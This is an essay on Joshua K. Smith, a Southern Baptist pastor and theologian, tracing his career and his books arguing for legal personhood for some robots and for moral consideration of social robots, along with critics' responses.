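# Joshua K. Smith: a Baptist pastor-theologian's career and writing on robots and AI

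## Who is Joshua K. Smith, and how did a pastor come to write about robots?

Joshua K. Smith is an American theologian who writes about robots, weapons and artificial intelligence. He trained at Baptist institutions, served in the US military, and by 2022 was senior pastor of a Southern Baptist church in Mississippi. *Robotic Persons* (2021), the first of his four books, argues that the law should treat some robots as persons, roughly as it treats companies. Smith thinks this would guard against the dehumanization of people. His later books cover how people ought to treat robots, the ethics of violent technology, and how AI might affect Christian theology.

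This is an odd argument for a Southern Baptist pastor to make. Evangelicals, the Protestants who stress the Bible's authority and personal conversion, generally believe that God made only humans in the divine image, and Smith does not dispute this. In *Robotic Persons*, he complained that evangelical scholars had barely looked at robots. By his count, the first evangelical publication on AI came only in April 2019, when the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, issued a statement of principles.

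First-time authors often say their subject has been neglected, so the claim deserves some suspicion. It does fit what others saw among evangelicals. In *A Handbook for Christian Engagement with AI*, a review of Smith's second book in Englewood Review of Books, the reviewer recalled a two-day event at which the question of robot persons came up. The subject got about ten minutes, with some people insisting that robot persons were impossible and others that God was still in control. The claim would be wrong about Christians in general, since Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches both computer science and theology, published *In Our Image*, a book on AI and the human spirit, in 2002. Smith later interviewed Herzfeld for a podcast.

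### From the Phalanx to seminary

Smith described his early years most fully in a July 2023 interview with U.S. Catholic, *AI isn't all doom and gloom, says this theologian*. In high school he expected to work with industrial robots, programming them and then watching what he had made. Few places taught that when he graduated, and his economic and social background put them out of reach. He joined the military mainly to get to college.

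There he worked with the Phalanx, which he calls a semiautonomous weapon system. It is a radar-guided rotary cannon, usually mounted on a ship as a last defence against incoming missiles and aircraft. A land version shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Once its crew switches the Phalanx to automatic mode, it can find, track and fire at a target without a further human command.

It is a little unclear how much Smith did with the weapon. In its introduction to the interview, the magazine says he was on teams that "programmed and operated" such weapons. Smith says only that he worked with the system and found it interesting to be close to it and see it run. He does not give his branch, rank or dates of service, and the branch can't be inferred from the weapon, since the Navy mounts it on ships and the Army has used the land version.

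The relation between the crew and the machine stayed with him. He told U.S. Catholic that people who design a system, write its code and put it to work eventually grow attached to it because they come to see it as one of the team. He thinks the same happens with bomb disposal robots. He also thinks humans have always tried to work out where they stand between machines and living nature, and have always wanted to merge with something more powerful than themselves. That longing fascinated him and, he says, led him to the humanities. It also explains why he treats robotics as a religious subject. If people build machines partly to escape weakness and death, theologians have been discussing that motive for a long time.

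Smith told this story in hindsight, when he had three books on the subject to explain. It is plausible, and nothing contradicts it, but it explains his interest in machines better than why he became a pastor. He doesn't mention a call to preach in the interview. He did discuss how he came to his faith two years earlier, in the Hey Human Podcast episode *Dr. Joshua Smith* (2021), so the religious side of his biography has origins beyond the weapon.

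Smith's interest in robot rights also has to do with race. In *Are Robots Racist?*, a guest post for the Christian podcast Truth Over Tribe, he recalls people often telling him that Black and white people were biologically different and that he should not date girls of colour. They cited a verse in Leviticus about crossbreeding livestock. Years later, while researching AI and personhood, he read scholars who opposed legal rights for robots and found their arguments too familiar, including the line "They are not like us." He adds that he does not equate a robot's servitude with chattel slavery. Still, he had heard people use theology to decide who counts and distrusted similar reasoning about robots, which helps explain why a pastor with no obvious stake in robot law reacted so strongly to the case against robot rights.

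### Degrees, a dissertation and a church

The short biography under that post is also the most complete list of Smith's qualifications. He took a BA in religion at William Carey University, a Baptist university in Mississippi, then a Master of Theological Studies at Gateway Seminary and a PhD in theology at Midwestern Baptist Theological Seminary, both run by the Southern Baptist Convention. He has no degree in engineering or computing. His first-hand knowledge of machines comes from the military and from later technical work.

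Smith's dissertation critiqued robotic futurism and its potential to dehumanize. Robotic futurism is his name for the visions of a future with humanlike robots that guide robotics research. In *Robotic Persons* he ties its three waves to three industries: machines that replace workers, automated war, and robots for sex or companionship.

None of the biographies gives the dissertation's title or year, but other evidence narrows the date. Hey Human Podcast introduced its guest as "Dr. Joshua Smith" on 27 May 2021, so he had the degree by then. His first book also looks a good deal like a reworked dissertation. It covers the same subject, and its introduction begins under the heading "Statement of the Problem", which is much more common in doctoral theses than in trade books. The introduction discusses the April 2019 statement on AI, so if the two texts are closely related, Smith probably finished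 the doctorate between the middle of 2019 and the spring of 2021.

Smith's work as a pastor is harder to document. The same Hey Human episode called him an "Evangelical pastor". The biography under the Truth Over Tribe post describes him as senior pastor of a Southern Baptist church in Mississippi, as do the 30 October 2022 notes to Metacast's *Understanding Robotic Futurism*, in the same words. An early speaker profile, Talks.co's *Joshua K. Smith*, places him in Jackson, the state capital. None of these sources gives the church's name or the date he started there. Southern Baptist churches govern themselves, so a pastor with unusual views on robots answers to his congregation rather than to a bishop.

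Some of Smith's comments on technology seem to reflect experience of running a church building. In *The Role of AI in Modern Ministry*, an undated interview from theFormed.life, he suggests that churches could use "dark fiber", internet cable that is in place but not switched on, to connect rural communities, especially in a crisis.

### The podcast and the Kirby Laing Centre

While he was a pastor, Smith also built a circle of acquaintances well outside the Southern Baptist world, largely through his podcast, *The Dolores Project*. His first guest was David Gunkel, a philosopher of communication and the author of *Robot Rights*, whom Smith introduced as the godfather of the field. Later guests included the legal scholar John Danaher, the roboticist Alan Winfield, and Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab, whose episode came out on 12 May 2023. Darling proposes thinking of robots the way people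 think of animals. Smith also invited people who were not his allies, including Burkhard Schafer, a professor of legal theory at Edinburgh, whose episode was titled "Robot Rights Doesn't Solve Anything", and Kathleen Richardson, who campaigns against sex robots. In one set of show notes, Smith wrote that his guests' views were not necessarily his own and that the project was meant to challenge assumptions.

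These contacts mattered for a theologian from a denominational seminary, and they seem to have led to academic work. Smith's *Faith, Technology, and the Ethics of AI* (2024) is a chapter in Gunkel's *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the academic publisher Edward Elgar. He argues that communities of faith belong in any discussion of ethical AI, partly because society now trusts code in much the way it once trusted divine providence. This is almost certainly the same man, although the handbook lists him only as "Joshua Smith", a common name. Three of the first five chapters are by Sven Nyholm, Eileen Hunt and Cindy Friedman, who had all been guests on The Dolores Project.

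Smith's only named institutional post outside the church is with the Kirby Laing Centre for Public Theology in Cambridge, England. Public theology addresses questions facing society as a whole, beyond church life. Podcast host Preston Sprinkle introduced Smith as co-chair of the Centre's Technology Hub in the notes to *Robot Theology, AI, and Sex Robots*, an episode about Smith's second book. Trivent, which published his third book, *Violent Tech* (2023), gave him the same title on the book's page in July 2023. Neither Sprinkle nor Trivent says when the appointment began or whether he still holds it.

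There is no sign of a teaching job. theFormed.life credits Smith with experience in "the military, ministry, and academia", but names no university. "Academia" may refer only to his doctorate and the handbook chapter.

### Pastor or security professional?

Through the summer of 2023, nearly everyone who introduced Smith called him a pastor. U.S. Catholic and Trivent both did so that July. Sprinkle called him a "pastor, author, and scholar" when he returned for the episode *Will AI Kill Us All or Help Us Write Better Sermons?*, which is undated but whose notes list *Violent Tech* as his most recent book. Two other biographies written since that book do not call him a pastor. The one from theFormed.life lists ministry among his experiences but does not mention a current church. The one on the publisher's page for Smith's *AI for Christian Theology* (2026) describes him as "a security professional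 with a background in AI and robotics". It mentions neither his ministry nor his doctorate, although the book is a work of theology.

Smith works in security as of 2026, but whether he still leads a church is unknown. No source reports that he stopped being a pastor. His technical career is not new either. In 2023, Trivent listed robotics, information security and information technology in his background, in the same paragraph that called him a pastor. Many Southern Baptist pastors hold a second job, so he could have been doing both then and could be now. CRC Press, which published the 2026 book, sells mostly to scientists and engineers and may have wanted a biography that suited them.

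### The four books

| Book | Date | Publisher | Kind of press |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robotic Persons: Our Future with Social Robots* | 2021 | WestBow Press | Self-publishing arm of the Christian publishers Thomas Nelson and Zondervan |
| *Robot Theology: Old Questions through New Media* | January 2022 | Resource Publications | Imprint of Wipf and Stock, a theological press in Oregon |
| *Violent Tech: A Philosophical and Theological Reflection* | July 2023 | Trivent Publishing | Small academic press in Budapest |
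| *AI for Christian Theology* | 2026 | CRC Press | Science and technology imprint of Taylor & Francis |

The last column matters because authors pay WestBow to publish their books, so the publication of *Robotic Persons* does not show that any editor or academic referee judged its argument sound. Publishers chose to take on the other three books, which are all short. Smith's *Robot Theology* (2022) has 154 pages, *Violent Tech* has 215 and the 2026 book has 142.

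The dates are reliable to the year, but not always to the month or day. Booktopia, an Australian bookseller, announced *AI for Christian Theology* for 16 April 2026, while Backstory, in London, listed it for 29 May. CRC Press gives only the year. Smith was still writing *Violent Tech* under the title *On Violent Technologies* when Metacast listed the 2022 interview.

Four terms recur in the arguments over these books. *Imago Dei*, Latin for "image of God", is the biblical teaching that God made humans in God's own image, and Christians often take it to set humans apart from everything else. Legal personhood is a legal status that carries some rights or duties. Companies and some rivers have it, and *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) notes that there are no agreed conditions for granting it. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it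 does. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally, even if, like a newborn baby, it can't be held responsible for anything.

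## Why does Smith want some robots to be legal persons?

Smith wants the law to treat some robots as persons because he thinks it would be good for humans. He does not argue in *Robotic Persons* that robots have earned the status or would suffer without it. His argument has three steps:

1. God made only humans in the divine image, so only humans have natural rights, the kind people have without any government granting them.
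2. People who can do whatever they like to humanlike robots will learn to treat other people the same way.
3. If the law gave qualified robots rights and duties, people could not use them without limit, and human dignity would be safer.

In the book's introduction, which WestBow Press has put online, Smith calls legal personhood a "bulwark against dehumanization" and defines it as rights, responsibility and accountability. He also writes that the closer robots come to human identity, the more they distort the image of God in humans. He doesn't explain how until later in the book, mostly where he discusses sex robots.

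### The image of God

The fullest account of those later chapters is a series of posts from June 2022 on Writer of Minds, a blog by a Christian who works on AI and quotes Smith with page numbers. According to the posts, Smith compares several theories of the image of God. He rejects the idea that it consists of an ability such as reason, because that would make humans who can barely reason lesser persons. He prefers to locate it in what God intends for humans, which applies to all of them regardless of ability. He concludes that robots will be made "in the image of humans, not in the image of God".

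This means progress in AI can't undermine his first step, because no robot could earn the image of God by passing a test. But Smith also writes that as robots become more like humans, humans image God less properly. If the image doesn't depend on ability, it is unclear why a very able robot would threaten it. The blogger sees a contradiction here, and I think Smith can resolve it only by arguing that robots change how people see one another without changing the image itself. That is a psychological claim, which theology can't establish.

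The blogger also argues that the image of God should pass from humans to robots, just as a photograph of a photograph of John Doe is still a picture of John Doe. This argument seems weaker, because if the image is a role that God assigned, copying a human's appearance or thinking does not copy the assignment. The blogger answers that humans could delegate the role to their robots, but Smith could reply that humans have no authority to delegate it.

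### Were evangelicals late?

Smith thinks most evangelicals see nothing left to discuss once they have established that robots can't bear God's image. He also blames the lack of discussion on a general belief that the technology is too far off to matter. He replies that nobody can predict when it will arrive, so it would be irresponsible not to plan for it, and that people around the European Parliament had begun discussing legal personhood for robots in 2014. Kirkus Reviews (2021) noted that the book also blames a long "cold war" between Christianity and science.

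Smith also welcomes the Southern Baptist ethics commission's 2019 statement on AI as a framework. He says the commission needs pastors, philosophers and theologians to work through the problems, and he sets out to do so. But in the statement's first article, the signatories deny that anyone should assign technology human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency. Smith can accept most of this by separating legal status from dignity. The denial of moral agency is harder for him to accept because he later says that robots can have it.

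He is wrong that the statement was the first evangelical publication on AI. *Artificial Intelligence & Moral Standing in Christian Ethics* (Matalon, 2021) begins with a 2007 blog post in which Russell Moore, a Southern Baptist ethicist, asked whether churches should baptise robots and human clones. RealClearReligion's *An Image of God for an Era of AI* (2025), almost certainly by Moore, describes his use of the same scenario in a final exam at The Southern Baptist Theological Seminary. Moore led the ethics commission when it issued the 2019 statement. In 2008 Russell Bjork, a computer scientist at an evangelical college, also published an article called "Artificial Intelligence and the Soul".

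This does not amount to much of a literature, so Smith's broader complaint about neglect still holds. DeBaets (2012) had already made that complaint about theologians in general in *The Robot as Person*, a doctoral dissertation at Emory University. She found only a few isolated theological works on robots.

### Four kinds of person

If robots lack God's image, in what sense could they be persons? Smith gave his clearest answer in his second book, *Robot Theology*. John Reader (2022), a British theologian who reviewed it, lists the four kinds of personhood that Smith distinguishes:

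- A moral person acts morally and is therefore also a moral patient.
- A psychological person is sentient, can suffer and has intentions.
- A legal person can exercise rights or be subject to the law.
- A relational person is one because of a relationship, or because of the part it plays in a moral actor's story.

A robot could be a legal and relational person without being a person in either of the other senses. Smith expected roughly this when he spoke to U.S. Catholic in 2023. He said AI makes decisions by "just computation", without consciousness or concern for anyone it might hurt. But he also predicted that once an affordable robot could help with the dishes, homework and family calendar, it would join the family as a dog does, and people would never again see it as less than a person in their story.

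Smith gave two examples of legal personhood. Governments can grant a river limited rights to protect it from pollution, and they have given Starship delivery robots certain pedestrian rights to let them use the pavement.

The river is a good example because New Zealand made the Whanganui a legal person in 2017 without anyone having to show that it thinks or feels. Two human guardians speak for it. In *Person, Thing, Robot*, a review of David Gunkel's book of that name, Smith (2023) similarly described legal personhood as recognition by a governing authority, not a set of properties. The delivery robot is a weaker example, because a law that lets a machine onto the pavement may only give its operator permission to send it there.

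According to Writer of Minds' *Robotic Persons III* (2022), Smith treats a body as necessary for personhood and says evangelicals and robotic futurists agree on this. The river comparison doesn't explain this condition. The blogger, who has spent a lifetime among evangelicals, had never heard of such an agreement and points out that Christians already believe in a person without a body, God. The condition would exclude chatbots and other AI that exists only as software.

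Smith's own argument suggests a better reason for distinguishing robots with bodies from programs than the one he gives. If the aim is to protect people's habits, a machine with a human face and body may matter more than a program. But people also hold long conversations with programs and might pick up habits from them too.

### Does mistreatment spread from robots to people?

Smith's argument depends on the claim that mistreating robots can lead people to mistreat humans. Kant similarly argued that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard in dealing with people. Writer of Minds' *Robotic Persons V* (2022) explains that, in Smith's view, someone used to a robot that never refuses may come to expect the same of a human partner. Smith sees abuse of a humanlike robot, or even a doll, as a rehearsal for harming a human. He also regards it as a form of self-harm, because it corrupts the abuser's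 character. He fears that the habit could strengthen the desire until the person gives up the substitute and commits a crime.

It sounds plausible, but so does the opposite. Some people have suggested that robots could give would-be abusers an outlet that spares real victims. There is little evidence to show which is right.

DeBaets made the same prediction as Smith and supported it with a 2007 experiment on violent video games by Nicholas Carnagey and colleagues. Students who had just played a violent game showed weaker heart rate and skin responses to footage of real violence than students who had played a nonviolent one. This suggests that simulated violence can dull reactions to real violence. However, the researchers took these measurements shortly after play and did not observe how the students treated anyone. Psychologists still disagree about whether violent games make players more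 aggressive.

A proper test would randomly assign people to robots that always comply or robots that sometimes refuse. Researchers would then follow them for months and observe how they treated partners, children or colleagues. Random assignment matters because people already inclined to abuse others may be the most likely to buy a robot they can abuse. Giving a third group machines that look nothing like humans would show whether a human appearance makes a difference. It would be hard to get ethics approval for such a trial with sex robots, but household assistants would be a reasonable place to start.

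If the result favoured Smith, it would justify some limits on what people do to robots, but it would not by itself justify personhood. Legislatures punish cruelty to animals without making the animals legal persons, and they could ban certain robots or certain uses of them in the same way. To close this gap, the largest in his argument, Smith needs to show that personhood would protect people better than ordinary regulation, which evidence about human habits can't establish.

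Smith also has an argument for legal personhood that depends less on cruelty. Writer of Minds reports his worry that people will think of robots as "just machines", that robots will then take over human roles, and that the humans who used to fill those roles will lose value too. Legal personhood would raise the value of the robot, and so raise the minimum value people place on the human. This argument also relies on a prediction about behaviour, that people will judge a worker's worth by the status of whatever could replace the worker, and will take that status from the law.

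### Sex robots and the right to refuse

Smith dislikes sex robots but does not call for a ban. He wants manufacturers to design them to assess a sexual encounter and be able to refuse it, and he wants the law to give them the right to refuse. Writer of Minds explains that, in Smith's reasoning, rejection by other adults is a kind of discipline that may push self-centred people to change, and a robot that always agrees lets them avoid that discipline. Smith writes that partners without consent, choice, respect and commitment "will always erode the sexual virtue".

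Of all Smith's applications of legal personhood, it would matter most for robots that can refuse their owners. An owner could still force a robot that refuses, or pay someone to switch the refusal off. If the robot had a legal right to refuse, those acts could be offences. But the refusal would only be what the manufacturer had programmed, and it is doubtful whether that counts as consent. Smith may not need it to, because if his theory is right, a programmed refusal could still teach the owner to accept a refusal.

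But Smith goes further and says that robots could count as moral agents here whether or not they are conscious. He argues that society can't measure consciousness in humans, so it shouldn't require it of machines. The blogger replies that if it is so hard to tell who is conscious, Smith shouldn't be sure that a robot could never be a real victim of abuse. I find this the most damaging objection to the book because it relies only on Smith's own premise. He could answer that robots have no souls, but he meant his argument about moral agency to avoid that sort of question.

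Smith does not seem to have replied publicly to the blogger, but he may have changed his mind about agency. According to Reader, he argues in *Robot Theology* that attributing moral agency to robots risks devaluing and dehumanizing people, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote a year earlier.

Kirkus Reviews most strongly criticized the book's wider views on sex. The reviewer found the book "often thoughtful" and well researched but "mired in outdated sexual ethics". Smith rejects "sex as a social right" and describes queer lifestyles as "sexual pollution" and "perversion", which the reviewer expected to alienate many readers. Again, no reply from Smith has turned up. His argument about refusal doesn't depend on these views, but they fit poorly with the book's aim of stopping people from treating one another as less than human.

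### Work, toil and lost jobs

Smith's objection to replacing workers with robots starts from Genesis. God gave humans work in the Garden of Eden before they sinned, so work is part of their purpose and not a punishment, although the curse turned it into toil. If people hand their work to robots, they give up part of what God made them for. The 2019 Southern Baptist statement contained a similar warning against using AI to move towards lives of pure leisure.

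The blogger Writer of Minds accepts the reading of Genesis but draws the opposite conclusion, that robots might take over the toil and leave people free for the work they want to do, just as painkillers have eased childbirth, another burden in the biblical curse. Smith had written that Christ "did not come to make humanity's work easier or less painful". The blogger calls this defeatist, since Christ healed people and told his disciples to do the same.

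Smith also worried that people would spend their extra leisure on media, and pointed out that mental health got worse in 2020, when the pandemic gave people more free time. That is poor evidence of what leisure does in normal times, because people were also isolated, frightened and grieving that year.

His later remarks on work are much stronger and focus more on economics. In his guest post for Truth Over Tribe, Smith wrote that self-driving lorries could disrupt more than a million American jobs, and that companies had a tax incentive to automate. He told U.S. Catholic in 2023 that a company can buy a $100,000 robotic arm, keep one or two people to maintain it and do without a whole staff. Goods would get cheaper and people might work less, but he did not believe everyone would profit.

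He was also less gloomy by then. He called the ideas behind new technology a "common grace", a gift that God gives to everyone, believers or not. That is somewhat closer to the blogger's view, though he was not answering the blogger.

As far as I can see, giving the robotic arm legal personhood would do very little for someone who loses a job to it. The arm does not look human, so people are unlikely to learn bad habits from it, and its higher legal status would not replace the worker's income. Retraining, taxes on automation or a share in the profits would address the problem that Smith described in 2023. Personhood would help only if it came with costs that made robots less attractive to employers, and a tax would be a simpler way to do that.

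### An earlier dissertation on the same subject

DeBaets had covered much of this nine years before *Robotic Persons*. The phrase "robotic futurism" is in her subtitle, and her last chapter deals with labour, war and sex. Writer of Minds shows that Smith cites her at least twice, on embodiment and on what moral agency requires. So he knew and used her work, although that does not prove he took his plan from her. His description of personhood as an "ever-widening picture of grace" is also very close to a heading in that chapter, "Widening the Circle of Grace".

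DeBaets differs from Smith on the main point, because she thinks a sufficiently humanlike robot could be a person in the full theological sense, able to receive God's grace and offer it to others. She would therefore keep robots for dangerous jobs simple and unaware, so that none of the robots sent to do them is a person. She is closer to Smith on sex robots, but would go beyond a right to refuse. Her ultimate test is whether the robot could leave an owner who mistreated it.

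### The pope's objection and the present law

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) starts from much the same belief about humans as Smith but rejects legal personhood for AI. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from experience what love or responsibility means. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that granting AI rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity".

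How far the pope's objection counts against Smith depends on what the robot's legal status includes. In 2021 Smith wanted robots to have responsibility and accountability as well as rights. The objection seems right about that proposal, because if a robot could be liable for an injury, its maker might try to use it to avoid liability, as owners sometimes use a company with no money. The objection is much weaker against the narrower proposal in *Robot Theology*, where, by Reader's account, Smith supports protections and negative rights, meaning rights not to be treated in certain ways. A rule against abusing a robot would not free its manufacturer from liability. As far as is known, Smith has not publicly answered the pope.

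Current law is consistent with the pope's position. No country is known to treat an AI system as a legal person, although Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, apparently for publicity. That year the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic persons", a possible status for the most advanced robots, but by 2020 it held that AI systems have no legal personality. At least two US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also excludes bodies of water, so a river like Smith's could not be a legal person there.

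## How does Smith think people should treat robots?

*Robot Theology* (2022) focuses more on how people should behave towards robots than on how the law should classify them. In the notes to his interview about the book, Sprinkle asks, "Is it okay to punch a robot in the face?" Smith's argument implies that it isn't, for a reason that concerns the person throwing the punch.

Social robots are built to interact with people as companions, carers or helpers. According to Reader, Smith thinks such a robot deserves moral consideration if it behaves so much like a human that mistreating it may cause "moral injury" to the person who does so. In this view, the robot does not need consciousness, moral agency or an inner self, and it does not need to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation whether the other party is a machine.

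In *Robotic Persons*, Smith objects to cruelty toward robots because it damages the person who is cruel, which is different from saying that it wrongs the robot. Suppose a man comes home angry every night and hits his companion robot, and nobody ever finds out. Smith's objection is that the man is damaging himself. If the robot felt pain, he would also be wronging the robot. Now suppose an engineer calmly kicks a walking robot to test its balance. The kick would still hurt a robot that felt pain, but Smith's reason gives hardly any ground for objecting, because the engineer isn't being cruel.

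Nyholm (2023) surveys other positions in *Social Robots and Society*. John Danaher thinks people should give moral consideration to any robot that consistently behaves like a being with moral status. David Gunkel asks whether people relate to robots as members of their moral community, regardless of the robots' properties. Vincent Müller thinks people can't wrong a robot any more than they can wrong a pencil or a toaster, though they may wrong its owner. Smith could agree with Müller and still object to punching a robot.

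Smith's view is probably closest to that of Robert Sparrow, who thinks that kicking a robot dog can reflect badly on the kicker but doubts that treating a robot well can reflect well on anyone. Smith is more hopeful, and in his guest post for Truth Over Tribe he sees room for "flourishing in human-robot relationships".

Smith's claim about moral injury is easier to defend than his earlier prediction that people who abuse robots will go on to abuse humans, because someone can become crueller without ever hurting another person. But the moral injury claim is also harder to test, since researchers would struggle to measure damage to character, whereas they can count assaults.

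Reader asks whether this is just a "watered-down version of human exceptionalism", the belief that humans stand apart from everything else. In this view, the robot matters only because a human might come to harm. He would prefer to start from "assemblages" of humans and things, in which agency is spread across the group and each part changes the others.

This objection seems to describe Smith's view correctly, and he might not mind it. He thinks humans are unique in their function, though not a separate kind of being. The objection is a bigger problem for his hope, in the Truth Over Tribe post, of widening the circle of moral consideration to non-human things. If a robot is included only because hurting it affects humans, the circle hasn't grown much. By contrast, people who object to cruelty to dogs mostly do so for the dogs' sake.

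### Four tests for a technology

Smith does not think technology is good or bad in itself. He reads the story of the Tower of Babel, in which God scatters people who are building a tower to heaven, in the same way. The builders' mistake was wanting to subvert their Creator, and there was nothing wrong with working together through technology. So he would judge each technology separately, using four tests that Reader lists:

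1. It must not conflict with God's moral law.
2. It must promote love as Christians understand it.
3. It must foster stewardship, the biblical idea that people look after a world that belongs to God.
4. It must not oppress people or limit their liberty and conscience.

A real product makes it easier to see what these involve. ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot that Intuition Robotics makes for older people, many of whom live alone. It starts conversations and reminds its owner to take her medicine. The application that follows is an illustration, not Smith's own verdict on ElliQ.

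The main worry under God's moral law is probably deceit. ElliQ has a lamp-like head and no human face, so few owners would mistake it for a person. A robot that told a woman with dementia that it loved her would be harder to excuse.

Whether ElliQ promotes love depends largely on the owner's family. It does if it prompts an owner to call her daughter more often, but not if the daughter stops visiting because her mother now has company, even if the mother is content.

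Stewardship covers both money and data. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that some US states subsidise companion robots through public health-care programmes. The same money could pay for visits from people. Sweatman also describes research by Clara Xie, a computer science doctoral student, who is asking older people what should happen to a robot and its owner's secrets after the owner dies.

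As for liberty, the owner should be able to switch ElliQ off and find out who has access to what she tells it. A robot should have her consent before it tells her daughter about missed pills.

So ElliQ could pass Smith's tests in one home and fail them in another. The tests seem better suited to judging how people use a robot than to approving or banning a model. Smith also doesn't say which tests matter more. Reporting a missed pill against the owner's wishes, for example, might be loving but might also limit her liberty.

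### Race and the robot as slave

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, about artificial people who work in a factory and eventually want their freedom. It derives from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. Smith thinks the word still fits. He told U.S. Catholic that people create robots to be servants, and that science fiction has often imagined them as Black.

In his guest post, Smith attributes the racial beliefs he grew up with in the American South to folk psychology, in which people use something they can see, such as skin colour, to explain things they can't. He recognised the line "They are not like us" in arguments against robot rights, and he traces both it and "Humans alone are made in the image of God" to defences of slavery before the Civil War.

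The second line is surprising because Smith believes it himself, or at least did in *Robotic Persons* a year earlier. He presumably objects to people using it to end the discussion. Still, two arguments can use the same words without being equally bad. Slaveholders were wrong in every way that mattered when they said "They are not like us" about people they had enslaved, but it is reasonable to say this about a machine that, as Smith believes, isn't conscious.

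Smith doesn't equate robot servitude with chattel slavery, in which some people own others as property, but he thinks nobody has a moral right to make chattel slaves of "anything or anyone". He adds that wanting to build things purely for forced servitude reveals more about the builders than about the robots.

Smith must mean machines that seem human enough for their owners to feel like masters, because his words, taken literally, would also rule out dishwashers. This reading brings the argument back to moral injury.

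Some scholars have said outright that robots should be slaves, most famously the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who used the phrase as the title of a 2010 essay. She wants people to build only robots they can use as tools and owe nothing to. Like Smith, she worries about dehumanization, but she thinks people cause it by treating machines as human. She and Smith may disagree less in practice than the word "slave" suggests, since neither would want a household to own a robot it thinks of as a person.

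In his 2023 review of *Person, Thing, Robot*, Smith also reports Gunkel's objection to reviving Greek and Roman slave laws as a model for governing robots. Gunkel thinks reviving these laws would impose one culture's norms on others and risk repeating the injustices of colonialism.

The strongest part of the Truth Over Tribe post is about problems for people that would be serious even if we owed robots nothing. Smith points out that soap dispensers and facial recognition systems often failed to recognise Black people properly, and that Black workers made up only 10.5 percent of the tech industry in 2018. He asks whether delivery robots will serve Black neighbourhoods or help to displace the people who live there. He also recommends Ruha Benjamin's work on PredPol, software that police used to predict where crimes would happen and decide where to patrol.

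### Friends and animals

When U.S. Catholic asked Smith about the ideal role for robots, he said he liked Kate Darling's comparison of robots to animals. In this view, robots are neither human nor alien, and they have a part to play in the community. He thinks this avoids the question of whether AI will ever be human. He believes it never will be, though it may still fool people.

The comparison with animals works well for attachment. People have worked alongside animals, loved them and mourned them for thousands of years without deciding that they were human. Some people already treat robots this way. Nyholm recounts that when Sony stopped supporting older models of its robot dog, AIBO, owners in Japan held funerals for them. The comparison works less well for cruelty, because a dog can suffer and, in Smith's view, a robot can't.

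In *Robot Theology*, Smith considers whether a robot can be a friend, starting from the biblical idea of friendship and adding modern philosophy and psychology. He concludes that friendship with a robot can supplement human friendship but can't replace it, because treating it as a replacement would devalue human relationships. He also worries about surveillance and about manipulation by whoever controls the robot.

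Reader asks whether some friendships with non-humans might be more reliable than those with humans. For some people they surely are, because a robot doesn't get bored or move away. But robots are unreliable in a different way, as AIBO's owners found out, because a robot companion lasts only as long as a company supports it.

Smith's view is harder to apply to a person who has no friends, since there is no human company for the robot to supplement. In *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (2026), Desai reports that the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler also calls AI a supplement to human company and an imperfect substitute for it, but sees it as an alternative for people living alone. Smith could accept that if the robot helped such a person meet others. If it only made loneliness bearable, his rule would seem to count against it, which looks harsh when the person has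 no other company.

### Presence without a body, and AI in church

Smith's chapter on pastoral ministry discusses whether someone who appears only on a screen is really present, a question many churches faced during the pandemic. Christians have traditionally been wary of disembodied presence. Smith thinks this has led them into an unholy alliance with physicalism, the view that only physical things exist. He argues that presence in the Bible involves more than biological material, so churches should accept a qualified form of presence without a body.

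This is quite a shift in emphasis from *Robotic Persons*, where Smith treated a body as necessary for personhood. The two positions are compatible, because a pastor on a video call still has a body somewhere else. But the argument supports online services much better than it supports AI, because on Smith's account of AI, a churchgoer typing to a chatbot is not in touch with a person.

He didn't draw that distinction when he spoke to U.S. Catholic in July 2023. He said churches should treat AI as they treat online church, as a supplement, not a substitute, and that nobody was arguing for a purely online church. That was an overstatement, since VR Church, founded in 2016, meets in virtual reality. He didn't expect robots ever to replace clergy or caregivers. He hoped for an AI something like a therapy dog, which would help with mental health and spiritual growth, but said there was "nothing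 on the market like that right now".

Even in 2023 this was only partly true. Paro, a robot seal that responds soothingly to touch, and Replika, a chatbot companion, were already well known. Religious robots also existed, including BlessU2, which gives blessings, and SanTo, which recites Bible passages. More Christians have since become open to such help. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth* (2026) reports that 48 percent of practising Christians now trust AI to help them grow spiritually.

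Boulware reported in *Survey* (2026) that one in three Americans trusts AI as much as a pastor. This doesn't refute Smith's prediction about clergy, because people can trust a chatbot without leaving their church for it. But that trust does make it harder to keep AI a "supplement", because churchgoers can decide for themselves what the chatbot replaces. Smith described part of the appeal in 2023, when he said people sometimes trust search engines more than other people because they feel less vulnerable.

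He also predicted that an affordable household robot would join the family like a dog, but that robot has not arrived yet. Home robots that are both helpful and lifelike remained "mostly a pipe dream" in June 2026, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), though some developers were getting closer.

### What reviewers made of the book

*Robot Theology* seems to have drawn more scholarly attention than Smith's self-published first book. Cindy Friedman reviewed it for the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* in July 2022, and Max Tretter's review, listed as *Book Review* (2023), appeared in *Theology and Science*. Gunkel wrote one of the publisher's endorsements, but he was hardly a neutral judge because he had been the first guest on Smith's podcast.

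Joel Wentz, a pastor in Maine, reviewed the book for Englewood Review of Books and admired its range. He found Smith fluent in current research, called the chapter on race perceptive and thought the bibliography a "gold mine". He couldn't easily imagine a better single-volume introduction, particularly from a Christian point of view. But he called the book "astonishingly short" and its brevity its "greatest shortcoming". By his count it has about 130 pages, fewer than 20 for each of its seven main chapters. He thought readers who already knew the subject would get more from the footnotes and appendices.

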